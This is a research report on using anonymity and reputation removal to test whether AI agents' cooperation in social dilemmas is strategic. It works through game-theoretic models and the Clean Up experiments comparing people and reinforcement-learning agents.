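# Anonymity and Reputation Removal as Tests of AI Agents' Cooperation

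## Reputation, anonymity and what the tests ask

In the study of cooperation, an agent's reputation is what others know or believe about its past conduct. Agents with a good reputation tend to get help, so an agent that wants help has a reason to let others see it helping. This makes cooperative behaviour hard to interpret. A program that shares resources with other programs may do so because its training made it helpful, or because it benefits from being seen to help. To try to distinguish these explanations, researchers hide who the partner is, delete the record of past conduct, or promise the agent that nobody will learn what it did. They then check whether an agent that cooperated when others could see still cooperates.

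Plato raised this question in the *Republic*, with a story about a ring that makes its wearer invisible and a debate over whether its owner would still act justly. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 2005), a review of the biology and economics of helping strangers, describes some players who help only to keep their own standing high and others who help because they care about their partners. Both kinds help no matter what the partner has done, so an observer who sees only the giving cannot tell them apart. Hiding the giving from others might separate them. In experiments, people donate much more readily when they know that others will hear of it, although some donate even when others won't.

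### The games

Nearly all of this research uses social dilemmas, situations in which each agent gains by not cooperating, whatever the others do, yet all do better if all cooperate than if none do. The smallest example is the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect (not cooperate). *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of language models in such games, uses the payoffs below. The first number in each cell goes to player A and the second to player B.

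| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **A defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B cooperates, A earns 3 by defecting and 2 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 1 by defecting and 0 by cooperating. Defecting earns A one extra point either way, and the same is true for B, so two players who each follow their own interest get 1 each instead of the 2 each they would get by cooperating.

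A game is a prisoner's dilemma when its payoffs satisfy T > R > P > S, where T is the temptation to defect on a cooperator, R is the reward for mutual cooperation, P is the punishment for mutual defection and S is the sucker's payoff. Son, Hailes and Musolesi (2026), in *The Role of Network Topology and Opponent Information in Shaping Cooperation*, also require 2R > T + S, so that two players can't do better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating throughout. The payoff values vary between studies. Jung, Oh and colleagues (2026), in *SODE*, a set of tests for language-model agents, use 5, 3, 1 and 0, which makes defecting on a cooperator worth two extra points instead of one. Cooperation rates from the two studies are therefore not directly comparable.

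The donation game splits the same conflict into one-way decisions. A donor can give up c points so that a recipient gains a larger number, b. If the donor declines, neither gets anything. Two players who each make this decision about the other, with c = 1 and b = 2, produce the table above once the experimenter adds one point to every payoff. The recipient of a single donation has nothing to decide, so the dilemma only appears when players change roles over many rounds. Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, started each agent with 10 units, doubled whatever a donor gave up, and had the agents alternate between donor and recipient. All the agents gain if they all give, but in the short run any one agent gains more by keeping its own units and accepting gifts from others.

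A public goods game extends the dilemma to a group. Members put tokens into a pool, and the experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including any who put in nothing. Hughes, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling human reputation-seeking behavior in a spatio-temporally complex public good provision game*, set out the traditional version, with 4 players, 20 tokens each and a multiplier of 1.6. A player who contributes g tokens finishes with

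20 − g + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

Each token contributed returns 0.4 (1.6 divided by 4) to its giver, who loses 0.6, while the group turns that token into 1.6. If nobody contributes, everyone keeps 20. If everyone contributes everything, the pool of 80 pays each player 32. If one player contributes nothing and the other three contribute everything, the pool of 60 pays each player 24, and the free-rider, who kept 20, ends with 44. The dilemma exists for any multiplier greater than 1 (so that the group gains) and smaller than the number of players (so that the giver loses).

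Human players can have very little money at stake. Volunteers in *Towards a Biopsychological Understanding of Costly Punishment* played this version for five euro cents a token, so a player could gain an extra 60 cents by free-riding on three full contributors.

### Direct and indirect reciprocity

A player who cares only about its own payoff has no reason to cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma that is played only once and leaves no record. It can have a reason to cooperate if its choice affects how others treat it later.

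Direct reciprocity means helping a partner because that partner may return the help later. Indirect reciprocity means helping because third parties learn of it and treat the helper better. It also includes helping those known to have helped others. Nowak and Sigmund summarize indirect reciprocity as "I help you and somebody else helps me".

In *Indirect Reciprocity; A Field Experiment*, van Apeldoorn and Schram (2016) studied a website whose members ask one another for free services. They created several new profiles that differed only in their history of serving others, and sent requests from them to many members around the world. Members were more likely to grant a request when the profile had a history of helping. Because the profiles were new, these members were responding to what the profile had apparently done for others rather than repaying a favour they had received themselves.

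*The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* explains that direct reciprocity depends on an individual's memory of a particular partner, while indirect reciprocity depends on the collective memory of a group. An agent can repay a favour only if it recognises whoever did it. To benefit from a good reputation, it needs others to observe its actions and pass the information on accurately, which Vallinder and Hughes give as the two requirements for reputation.

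The simplest formal measure of reputation is the image score, the number of times an agent cooperated minus the number of times it defected. *Evolution of Indirect Reciprocity by Image Scoring / The Dynamics of Indirect Reciprocity* (Nowak and Sigmund, 1998) uses it in a model of the donation game. Every player starts at 0, gains a point for helping and loses a point for refusing, and everyone can see everyone's score. A player's strategy is a threshold k, and the player helps only recipients whose score is at least k. Scores run from −5 to +5, so a player with k = −5 helps everybody and a player with k = +6 helps nobody. In one simulation of 100 players, strategies that earned more left more copies in the next generation, and by generation 166 k = 0 had displaced all the others. Players with k = 0 help newcomers and anyone who has helped at least as often as they have refused. The same two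 players almost never met twice, so direct reciprocity could not have produced the result. Cooperation in the model depends on enough donors knowing enough scores, and hiding the scores removes that knowledge.

Experimenters often rule out direct reciprocity so that they can study indirect reciprocity. The donation game suits this because the recipient makes no move that could answer the donor's. *The Reciprocity Gradient* (2026) gives this as the reason the game is popular in reputation research. Vallinder and Hughes went further and arranged their pairings so that no agent ever faced a former partner. Tewolde and colleagues test both kinds of reciprocity. In their repetition condition, an agent plays the same partner repeatedly and remembers what happened. In their reputation condition, it meets new partners each round and sees a history of their past play.

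### What a test can remove

Reputation removal is any change to a game that takes away identity cues, records of past conduct or observability but leaves the payoffs of a single round unchanged. If the payoffs changed too, an agent might cooperate less simply because cooperating had become less rewarding.

An identity cue is anything that lets an agent tell one partner from another, such as a colour, a name or an index number. The record is whatever the agent can see of the partner's past conduct. Observability is whether those who may deal with the agent later will learn what it chose.

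Suppose a donor can pay 1 point to give a recipient 2. The recipient's name is Blue, and Blue helped on four of its last five turns as donor. An experimenter can take away any one of the three kinds of information and keep the other two:

| Version | What the donor sees | Who learns of the donor's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | "Blue", helped 4 times out of 5 | Later partners |
| Identity cue removed | A fresh random name, helped 4 times out of 5 | Later partners |
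| Record removed | "Blue", with no history | Later partners |
| Observability removed | "Blue", helped 4 times out of 5 | Nobody, Blue included |

If a random name replaces "Blue", the donor cannot tell whether the two have met before, so it cannot repay an old favour or punish an old refusal. It can still prefer recipients with good records. If the record is removed, the donor has only its own memory of Blue, if it has one. If nobody will learn of the choice, the donor knows as much about Blue as before and can still reward Blue's good conduct, but doing so does not improve its own reputation. A donor that helped only for the sake of later returns should then stop helping.

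This separation holds for one donor making one decision. If an experimenter deletes every record in a population, future partners cannot see each agent's own choices either, so the deletion removes observability as well. Separating the effects of records and observability requires some asymmetry, for example a donor who decides without seeing a record but knows that others will see the donor's own.

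Some experiments vary one thing at a time. Son and colleagues trained 32 agents whose input contained the opponent's last 1, 5 or 10 moves, and tested each history length with and without the opponent's index number, written as five binary digits. Jung and colleagues varied a partner's public score between high, medium and low. In separate conditions, they told the agent either that future opponents would see its choice or that its choice was anonymous and would not be recorded. These games lasted one round, which ruled out direct reciprocity.

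The effects of cues and records can also differ considerably. *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group* (2026) reports on language-model agents that divided points between members of their own group and outsiders. When agents could keep the points they didn't give away, a bare group label produced about 2 points of favouritism out of 10. A history of past rounds had an effect of roughly 3.5 to 8 points in 11 of the 15 models. An experiment that removed the label and the history together would have hidden this difference. A group label is a coarser cue than a name, however, because it does not identify an individual partner.

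Many experiments remove several things at once, and researchers tend to call the result "anonymous" whatever the combination. In Hughes and colleagues' anonymous condition for human players, all the other players had the same colour and their contributions were not displayed. In *Social Catalysts, Not Moral Agents* (2026), a public goods experiment with language models, "anonymous" meant that agents saw the group's average contribution instead of each member's. Jung and colleagues describe one of their group experiments as fully anonymised because agents could not connect a partner with any earlier match, but each match lasted ten rounds and agents could see the previous moves in it, so direct reciprocity was still possible within the match. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) describes telling models that the experiment was fully anonymous and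 giving their counterparts names like "Anonymous43". Such a name conceals who the counterpart is, but it is still an identity cue if it stays the same from round to round.

### Two kinds of agent, and when the removal happens

Multi-agent reinforcement learning trains several agents by trial and error in a shared environment, with each adjusting its behaviour to raise its own reward. The agents usually start with no knowledge of the game. They store what they learn in a neural network that turns observations, such as the pixels on a screen or the opponent's last few moves, into actions.

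A language-model agent is a language model that reads the rules and state of a game as text and replies with a move. It has already learned much from human writing, including how people behave when others are watching. The same model can play any game an experimenter can describe to it.

Training directly strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reinforcement-learning agent its reward. In a typical experiment with a language-model agent, by contrast, the payoffs are numbers in the prompt, and the agent pursues them only to the extent that its instructions and earlier training lead it to. Vallinder and Hughes included the goal of maximising units in the prompt. The models in *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* received the same instructions as the people in an earlier study, including a description of a $30 lottery that had no consequences for a model.

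The timing of a removal matters as much as what is removed. Training-time removal takes reputation away while agents are still learning, which shows whether cooperation develops when a good reputation brings no benefit. In test-time removal, agents lose reputation only after they have learned their behaviour, so the test shows whether cooperation that developed under other conditions continues. An agent may pass this second kind of test out of habit, because it has not yet had a chance to learn that defecting has become safe.

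Hughes and colleagues used training-time removal for their artificial agents. They trained one population of 120 agents with identities visible and another 120 under anonymity, and evaluated each group only in the condition it had trained in. Their 120 human participants played seven episodes in each condition, with half of the groups starting in the anonymous one, and already had a lifetime of experience dealing with identifiable people. Because the artificial agents never switched conditions, their results cannot show what an agent that learned to cooperate with identities visible would do if it suddenly became anonymous.

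Experimenters normally remove reputation information from language-model agents at test time, after the developer has finished training the model. Vallinder and Hughes's design falls somewhere between removal at test time and removal during training. Their agents write down strategies, the half that finish with the most units survive, and newcomers read the survivors' strategies before writing their own. This process runs for ten generations. The underlying model never changes, but the strategies do, so hiding reputations from the first generation onward would interfere with something close to learning.

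## When self-interested agents should stop cooperating

When an agent keeps cooperating after it loses its reputation, an experimenter can learn from this only by knowing what a purely self-interested agent would have done. In game theory, this depends on who can see what, how long the game lasts and how much the agent values later rounds. A self-interested agent would usually defect, but in some anonymous groups selfish agents can keep cooperating without reputations.

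### How visible a record has to be

In the image-scoring simulation described earlier, every player could see every score. Nowak and Sigmund also analytically solved a simpler version in which players see only some of the scores. A player's image is good if it helped on its last turn as donor and bad if it refused. Defectors never help. Discriminators help recipients with a good image and refuse those with a bad one. A discriminator knows a given recipient's image with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good. In each round, a player is equally likely to be a donor or a recipient.

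Consider a donor surrounded by discriminators. Helping costs it c now. With a good image, it will get help whenever it is a recipient. With a bad image, it will get help only from players who haven't heard, which happens with probability 1 − q. A good image is therefore worth b × q for each turn as a recipient. The image lasts until the player's next turn as donor, and in a long game a player has on average one turn as recipient between two turns as donor. So helping pays if

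b × q > c, which is the same as q > c/b.

In words, the chance of knowing a partner's reputation must exceed the ratio of cost to benefit. If the game may stop early, the donor may never get its turn as recipient, and Nowak and Sigmund show that the average number of rounds must then exceed (bq + c)/(bq − c). With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for q is 0.2:

| Chance of knowing an image (q) | Value of a good image per turn as recipient | Average number of rounds needed |
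|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | more than 1.5 |
| 0.5 | 2.5 | more than 2.3 |
| 0.3 | 1.5 | more than 5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | no number is enough |
| 0 | 0 | no number is enough |

At zero visibility, a player that always refuses gets as much help as one that always gives, and saves a point every time it is the donor.

At q = 0, discriminators help everybody, because they assume that anyone they know nothing about is good. If an experimenter hid all the images at test time, a population of discriminators would keep cooperating at the full rate, even though their rule had spread only because it benefited the players who used it. Cooperation would fall later, once selection or further learning had favoured players that refuse to help.

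The condition q > c/b is necessary but not sufficient. Discriminators also have to be common enough at the start, because a few of them among many defectors earn too little to spread. Cooperation is also harder to sustain in larger groups, where the same number of observers is a smaller share of the players. When about ten randomly chosen players observed each interaction in Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperative strategies made up an average of 90% of the population in groups of 20, 47% in groups of 50 and 18% in groups of 100. Finally, a good score helps a player only if donors consider it. In simulations where players looked at their own score and ignored the recipient's, fewer than 0.1% of interactions were cooperative.

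### Why it matters whom an agent refused

Under image scoring, a donor loses a point for refusing a defector, just as it does for refusing a generous player. A discriminator therefore makes itself less likely to receive help each time it punishes someone, and a selfish agent would often do better to help the defector and protect its score. Nowak and Sigmund's long simulations, which include random mutation, cycle partly because players gain nothing by punishing. While defectors are rare, players who help everyone do as well as discriminators, so their share can drift upwards. Once these unconditional helpers are common, defectors can exploit them and take over, until discriminators drive the defectors out again. Tewolde and colleagues describe players that always cooperate as second-order free riders, because they leave the burden of punishing defectors to others.

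Later theories deal with this by judging a refusal according to who the recipient was. Wei, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect reciprocity beyond pairwise interactions*, classify such rules, called social norms, by the information they use. A first-order norm, such as image scoring, uses only the donor's action. A second-order norm adds the recipient's reputation, and a third-order norm adds the donor's own reputation as well. The theoretical biologists Hisashi Ohtsuki and Yoh Iwasa identified eight third-order norms that support cooperation especially well, and researchers call them the leading eight. All eight agree on these judgements:

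- A donor who helps a good recipient becomes or remains good.
- A donor who refuses a good recipient becomes or remains bad.
- A good donor who refuses a bad recipient remains good.

That leaves three cases with a bad recipient: a good donor helps, a bad donor helps, or a bad donor refuses. Each can count as good or bad, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 norms.

The third judgement lets agents punish defectors without harming their own reputations, but it requires observers to have more information. A record reading "helped 4 times out of 5" doesn't show whether the one refusal exploited a helper or punished a defector, so agents who see only such records can't apply any of the leading eight. An experiment that shows past actions but not whom they affected therefore removes information these norms require. Researchers disagree about how much this matters in practice. Tewolde and colleagues note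 that the extra information helps in theory, but first-order rules seem to describe human behaviour better.

### Patience and the last round

An agent that cares only about the present has no reason to help, even if its record is perfectly visible. Game theorists describe patience with a discount factor, γ, between 0 and 1, where a point in the next round is worth γ points now. The discount factor can also stand for the chance of a next round. In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, an experiment with human players, Duffy and Ochs (2008) drew a number from 1 to 100 after each round and ended the game if the number was above 90, which corresponds to γ = 0.9.

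Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, a study of gossip among language-model agents, work out how much patience a donation game requires. In their version, agents alternate between donor and recipient, meet a new partner each time and see everything that anyone has done. Suppose that all agents help until someone refuses, and that after the first refusal nobody ever helps again. A donor who helps pays c now, receives b in the next round, pays c in the round after that, and so on. The total value of this stream is

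−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. Helping is at least as good as refusing when γ ≥ c/b, so the agents can sustain cooperation under that condition. With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold is again 0.2. The stream of payoffs from cooperating is worth about 18.4 points at γ = 0.9 and about −0.5 at γ = 0.1. The ratio c/b appears in both conditions because the donor always gives up c for certain and gets back b at a discount. The discount reflects incomplete information in one case and delay in the other.

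This result shows that patient agents can cooperate, but not that they will. Universal refusal is also an equilibrium at any level of patience, since no agent gains by helping others who will never help anyone. The derivation also assumes that the records are accurate. *Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2025) shows that when players can add or remove signals in their own records, those who expect to live long enough almost never cooperate, even though such patience normally supports cooperation.

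A known last round removes the incentive to cooperate even if the records are complete and accurate. Suppose everyone knows that the game ends after round 10. A donor in round 10 has no later round in which to benefit from a good reputation, so it refuses to help. Donors in round 9 know that nobody will help in round 10 whatever they do, so they refuse too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Zhu and colleagues prove that refusing in every round is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium, meaning the only set of plans in which each agent's plan is still its best choice at every point in the game.

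Experimenters can avoid this by ending the game at random. Tewolde and colleagues, for example, toss a biased virtual coin after each round to decide whether to play another. Zhu and colleagues point out that Vallinder and Hughes used a finite game, in which cooperation is not an equilibrium even though agents can see what others did. Agents who know the length of such a game and still cooperate have departed from the selfish prediction before anyone hides a reputation. The drop in cooperation after reputations are removed then can't measure strategic cooperation in the strict sense, because fully strategic agents would not have been cooperating before the removal.

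### Retaliation without names or records

In a game with no known end, it may be that only the recipient sees what the donor did, which economists call private monitoring. Zhu and colleagues state that in this case, too, the only subgame-perfect equilibrium is for every agent to refuse every time. In their proof, V is the value of all later rounds to the donor. If V is the same whether or not the donor helps, then helping yields −c + γV and refusing yields γV, so refusing is better by c.

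Work from the 1990s seems to contradict this. In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement*, Kandori (1992) gave an example of a community that sustains cooperation even though each member knows only its own experience. In *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching*, Ellison (1994) found that such cooperation doesn't require extreme patience and can survive small amounts of noise. The players in these models can't recognise one another and have no records to consult.

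The mechanism is contagious retaliation, in which every player cooperates until a partner defects on it and from then on defects on everyone. Its later partners do the same, so a single defection spreads until cooperation collapses and the original defector loses too.

In a group of four, the players form two random pairs each round, and each player can give up 1 point to give its partner 2. The discount factor is 0.9. If all four always help, each nets 1 point a round, for a discounted total of 10. If player A instead defects on player B in round 1, A collects 2 points while giving up nothing. In round 2 both A and B defect. With probability 1/3 they meet each other, A gets nothing, and the same probabilities apply in the next round. With probability 2/3 they meet the two remaining cooperators, A collects another 2 points, and all four defect from the next round on. A's expected discounted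 total is about 3.7 points, far less than the 10 from cooperating.

The threat also has to be credible. B could stop or slow the spread by continuing to help, so A should fear retaliation only if B gains by retaliating. B would lose 1 point by helping in round 2. Helping would benefit B only if B met a cooperator in round 2 (probability 2/3) and then met that same player, still cooperating, in round 3 (probability 1/3), when B could exploit it for 2 points. This chance is worth 0.9 × 2/3 × 1/3 × 2 = 0.4 points, less than the 1 point lost, so B does better by defecting. Deb and González-Díaz (2019), in *Enforcing social norms*, explain that the prisoner's dilemma is a favourable case because defecting always brings an immediate gain, even as a punishment.

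The threat weakens as the benefit grows. If b = 5, B's two options in this example are equal, and if b is any higher, B should absorb the loss and keep helping. Duffy and Ochs explain that retaliation can also be hard to sustain in large groups, because a player who retaliates early in the spread destroys a lot of cooperation that would have benefited it. Ellison's solution uses a random signal, visible to everyone, that determines when players stop punishing and start cooperating again. Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, later proved a much more general result for patient players, which covers many games besides the prisoner's dilemma and requires no records, messages or shared signals.

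Zhu and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion because of two assumptions in their proof. They assume that the same two agents never meet again, which rules out direct retaliation. They also assume that all the other agents respond only to public information, which rules out retaliation against strangers. In Kandori's and Ellison's models, players respond to defections they have privately experienced, and in a fixed group the consequences can eventually reach the defector. The first assumption is also hard to reconcile with an endless game, because each agent in a group of N runs out of new partners after N − 1 rounds. The proposition is best read as a result about very large populations whose members ignore what strangers have done to them. It does not follow from private monitoring alone. The language-model agents in the same study could recall their own past rounds, so the rules allowed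 them to retaliate against strangers.

Duffy and Ochs tested whether contagious cooperation arises in practice. Their payoffs allowed it in groups of up to 30, and they had people play in groups of 6 and 14. When partners were anonymous and randomly matched, defection quickly became the norm.

Theory also gives reason for doubt. *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) considers large groups in which an unknown number of players always defect. If a rational player starts to copy them, the group looks just as it would with one more habitual defector, so others can hardly detect the change and can't deter it. On a scale from 0 (undetectable) to 1 (certain to show), the detectability of this deviation is about 0.37 if a large group contains one habitual defector on average, and about 0.13 if it contains ten. As the group grows and the number of defectors becomes harder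 to guess, rational players defect almost always. *Communication and Community Enforcement* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2020) shows that letting players recognise each other doesn't solve the problem if any two of them rarely meet, but letting partners exchange messages when they meet restores cooperation.

So cooperation under anonymity does not by itself prove an unselfish motive. A selfish agent in a small, stable group may cooperate because it expects that any defection would spread until strangers defect on it. This explanation does not apply if the agents play a single round or know which round is the last, and it is weak if the group is large and probably contains habitual defectors. An experimenter who can't arrange any of these conditions could plant one defector and watch how its victims treat other partners. An agent following the contagious strategy would begin to defect on partners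 who had done it no harm, whereas an agent that valued other players' payoffs would have no obvious reason to.

### Groups and the unidentified member

In a public goods game, an agent can't help one member and refuse another, because everybody shares the pool. A norm for groups must therefore specify how an agent should act when some members have good reputations and others have bad ones.

Wei and colleagues model this with groups drawn at random from a very large population. Each member either contributes 1 or keeps it, and contributions are multiplied by R. Everyone has a public reputation, good or bad, and both the norm and the players' strategies can depend on a player's own reputation and on how many of the others have good reputations. For groups of three, they searched for combinations of a norm and a cooperative strategy that no other strategy could invade, allowing for occasional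 mistakes in acting and judging. They found 656 such combinations at R = 2, but only 128 at R = 1.1, where cooperation creates little extra value.

These 128 share a core rule, which the researchers summarise as "all good, help; one bad, halt". Members should contribute when all the others are good. If exactly one of the others is bad, a good member should withhold, and it keeps its good reputation when it does. The norms can vary in how they treat groups with more than one bad co-player because such groups are rare in a population that cooperates. With one co-player instead of two, the rule reduces to the leading eight. Wei and colleagues call the rule necessary and sufficient for cooperation. This holds at R = 1.1 but is too strong for R = 2, where 528 other combinations are also stable, though they do less well.

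The rule is strict because free-riding in a group is hard to punish otherwise, and innocent members bear part of the punishment. The rule can also make cooperation collapse permanently. Under 12 of the 128 combinations, this happens when the number of members with good reputations is below a threshold, because members with bad reputations then can't find enough good partners to redeem themselves.

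The model gives every member a known reputation, so it doesn't cover a member whom nobody can identify, but its payoffs still show what is at stake. Suppose there are three players, one of them unidentified, and R = 2. If the other two treat the unidentified player as bad, they stop contributing under the rule. If the unidentified player also contributes nothing, all three earn 0 instead of the 1 each they would earn by cooperating. If the other two treat the unidentified player as good, they keep contributing, and that player can earn 4/3 by free-riding while each contributor earns 1/3. In that case, a selfish player whom nobody can identify, now or later, should free-ride.

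Treating unidentifiable members as bad prevents more cooperation as groups grow. If each member independently has a 10% chance of being unidentifiable, a player in a group of three can identify both others 81% of the time. In a group of ten, it can identify all nine others only 39% of the time, so a player that treats unknown members as bad would withhold its contribution in most rounds. But Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022) show in *Bad Apples in Symmetric Repeated Games* that when a large population includes members who never contribute, voluntary provision of a public good fails even if the others can identify contributors and reward them with money.

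Language models may not apply the strict rule. Wei and colleagues asked two models from 2025, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to judge actions in the three-player game, with 50 runs for each case. Given only the basic facts, both models mostly approved of contributing and disapproved of withholding, whatever the other players' reputations, a pattern similar to image scoring. When the prompt explained that a norm must also resist free riders, they approved of withholding more often, especially when both co-players had bad reputations. With exactly one bad co-player, they approved of it only in a minority of runs. If models act on these judgements, they will often keep contributing alongside a known free rider. Hiding that member's record would then change their behaviour less than the theory predicts for self-interested players.

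## Making group members indistinguishable: the Clean Up experiments

Researchers at Google DeepMind used a simple video game called Clean Up to test anonymity in groups of learning agents and groups of people. *A multi-agent reinforcement learning model of reputation and cooperation in human groups* (McKee, Hughes and colleagues, 2021) first described the experiments, and Hughes and colleagues reinterpreted the same data in 2025. Both people and agents did less for the group when its members looked alike. The measured fall was modest for people, and the agents' larger fall was partly due to how the researchers designed them, though Hughes and colleagues conclude that anonymity "destroys cooperation" in this game.

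### The orchard and the river

In Clean Up, five players move around a grid of 23 by 16 squares, with an orchard in one area and a river in another. Players score by collecting apples. Pollution builds up in the river at random, and the dirtier the river is, the more slowly apples grow back. A player can clear pollution with a water beam, but has to leave the orchard to do so and collects no apples in the meantime.

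The chance that an apple grows back at a given step is

maximum chance × (D − F)/(D − A),

where F is the polluted fraction of the river, D is the fraction at which growth stops, and A is the fraction below which growth stays at its maximum. The agents' version used a maximum of 0.03, with D = 0.32 and A = 0. With 16% of the river polluted, the chance was therefore 0.015, half the maximum, and at 32% it was zero. The researchers gave people a more forgiving version to allow for differences in reaction time. Apples grew at full speed until pollution reached 30% and stopped growing at 60%. Episodes also lasted 2,000 steps for people (about two minutes) and 1,000 for agents, so raw scores are not comparable between the two.

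A clean river is a public good because it speeds up apple growth for everyone, including players who never leave the orchard. In the human data, a player who cleaned for one step more than the group average collected about one apple fewer than average, but each extra step of cleaning in the group's average was associated with about 3.7 more apples per player.

In one respect, though, Clean Up is not a strict social dilemma. Hughes and colleagues classed anyone who cleaned for at least 76 steps in an episode as a cooperator. People collected 372 apples each when all five cooperated and 110 each when nobody did. A lone defector collected 466 by free-riding on four cooperators. But a lone cooperator collected 150, more than the 110 in groups with no cooperators. A selfish player whom nobody can identify may therefore still have a reason to clean if nobody else does. This comparison isn't conclusive,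 because groups with one cooperator may have differed in other ways from groups with none. Still, cleaning that continues under anonymity is weaker evidence of an unselfish motive than giving in a one-round donation game, where the donor gets nothing back.

### What anonymity took away

In the identifiable condition, each player had a different colour, and five bars on the screen showed how much each group member had cleaned recently. In the anonymous condition, people saw their own avatar in blue, the other four in lavender, and only their own bar.

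This change removed identity cues, records and observability together. It also removed information that helps a group coordinate, since a player who can see the other players' bars knows whether anyone is cleaning the river. Players in both conditions could give up 4 points to fine another player 40, but they could reliably target a habitual free-rider only in the identifiable condition. People may therefore have cleaned less under anonymity for reasons other than the loss of reputation.

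The questionnaires suggest reputation played some part. On a seven-point scale, people rated their concern about what others thought of their cleaning at 4.0 on average in the identifiable condition and 1.8 in the anonymous one. About 94% said they had paid attention to the five bars.

The 120 participants played in 24 groups of five, and half the groups started with the anonymous condition. Participants earned a fixed £15 plus half a penny per point and didn't know exactly how long an episode would last.

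The researchers trained the two populations separately. Each agent learned from 100 million steps of play, in groups of five drawn at random from its own population. The researchers then switched learning off, divided each population into 24 groups and had each group play seven episodes, as many as people played in each condition.

### How far cooperation fell

The table gives the averages per group and episode. A larger F statistic means that the difference between conditions is larger relative to the unexplained variation. All six differences have p < 0.0001.

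| | People, identifiable | People, anonymous | F | Agents, identifiable | Agents, anonymous | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steps spent cleaning | 396 | 337 | 199.4 | 422 | 299 | 1,090.7 |
| Group return (points) | 1,227 | 982 | 89.4 | 604 | 339 | 2,030.3 |
| Turn-taking score (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.58 | 29.4 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 758.3 |

Under anonymity, people cleaned 15% less and earned 20% less than when they were identifiable, while agents cleaned 29% less and earned 44% less. Anonymity therefore reduced cooperation among people but did not destroy it. Earnings fell by more than cleaning did, which is consistent with anonymous groups also coordinating less well.

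The F values are a poor guide to the size of an effect, and those for the agents need particular care. All 24 groups in a condition came from the same 120 agents, which had learned by playing with one another, so the groups are not 24 independent attempts at learning the game. The test establishes that these two populations behaved differently, but not how often a second pair of training runs would produce the same difference.

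The human and agent experiments also test different things. People played in both conditions, so the experiment tested whether they changed their behaviour when the colours and bars disappeared or came back. The effect of anonymity did not depend detectably on which condition came first (p = 0.42 for cleaning and 0.63 for return). Group earnings also did not change significantly between the first and last episodes of either condition, although with 12 groups in each comparison only a large trend would have been detectable. So people seem to have adjusted almost at once, without needing several episodes to learn that free-riding had become safer.

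The agents never switched between the identifiable and anonymous conditions, so the experiment shows only how cooperation develops. To test whether learned cooperation survives anonymity, the researchers could have moved agents from the identifiable population into the anonymous condition, first with learning turned off and then with it on. An immediate fall in cleaning would mean that it depended on what the agents could see at the time, while a gradual fall would mean that they had to learn that cleaning was no longer worthwhile.

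### A penalty for falling behind

Ordinary self-interested learners rarely discover cleaning in this game. Cleaning costs apples now, and the benefit comes later and goes to everybody. Hughes and colleagues therefore gave each agent a second source of reward in addition to apples. At each step, the agent compares its own recent cleaning with the group average and pays a penalty for any difference:

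- If it is below the average, the penalty is α times the shortfall.
- If it is above the average, the penalty is β times the excess.

The values varied slightly between agents, but α averaged about 2.7 and β about 0.18. If the group's average cleaning level is 4, an agent at 3 receives a penalty of 2.7 × 1 = 2.7, and an agent at 5 receives a penalty of 0.18 × 1 = 0.18. The penalty for cleaning less than the average is therefore about 15 times the penalty for cleaning more than it by the same amount.

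An agent's cleaning level shrinks by 3% at every step and rises by 1 if the agent cleaned during that step. If the agent stops cleaning, the level falls by half in about 23 steps and by 95% in about 100 steps, which is a tenth of an episode.

The penalty helps cleaning spread once it starts, but it doesn't reward agents for cleaning, because the extra reward is at most zero and a group in which nobody cleans also gets zero. Suppose all five agents are at 0 and one of them cleans for a single step. Its level rises to 1 and the group average to 0.2. The cleaner is 0.8 above the average and gets a penalty of 0.14, while each of the other four is 0.2 below and gets a penalty of 0.54. The others can reduce their penalty by cleaning as well. Hughes and colleagues report that, by the end of training, the penalties were small compared with the reward from apples. They interpret the penalty as a nudge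 that leads the population to discover cleaning.

The researchers call this a motivation for reputation and base it on competitive altruism, the theory that people try to appear more generous than their peers because generous people attract better partners and allies. The model leaves out the benefit of attracting partners and allies. Each agent is penalized for contributing less than the average, whether or not others treat frequent cleaners any better. Because the researchers built this concern for relative contribution into the agents directly, it is not strategic cooperation as this report uses the term, where an agent helps because it expects to gain later from how others respond.

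### How much of the agents' fall was built in

Anonymity gave the agents worse data about who had cleaned. The penalty is calculated from the same data, so the anonymous condition interfered with the reward that had made cleaning attractive. McKee and colleagues acknowledge this in their 2021 account, explaining that identifiability lets the motivation for reputation take effect and that anonymity weakens its influence.

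The two accounts report identical statistics but describe the interference differently. According to McKee and colleagues, an agent in the anonymous condition received no information about cleaning by anyone more than nine squares away. According to Hughes and colleagues, the data contained "substantial noise". Both accounts give the same reason for the interference: people can still briefly keep track of nearby players even when everyone looks alike.

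The difference matters because a cut-off would weaken the penalty. Suppose three agents in the orchard have cleaning levels of 0 and two at the river have levels of 10. The true average is 4, so the penalty for each agent in the orchard should be 2.7 × 4 = 10.8. But if both cleaners are more than nine squares away from one of these agents and any earlier sightings have faded, the average appears to that agent to be 0 and its penalty is 0. The agent can avoid the penalty by staying in the orchard, away from the river, where it also collects the most apples, so a fall in cleaning would follow almost directly from the design.

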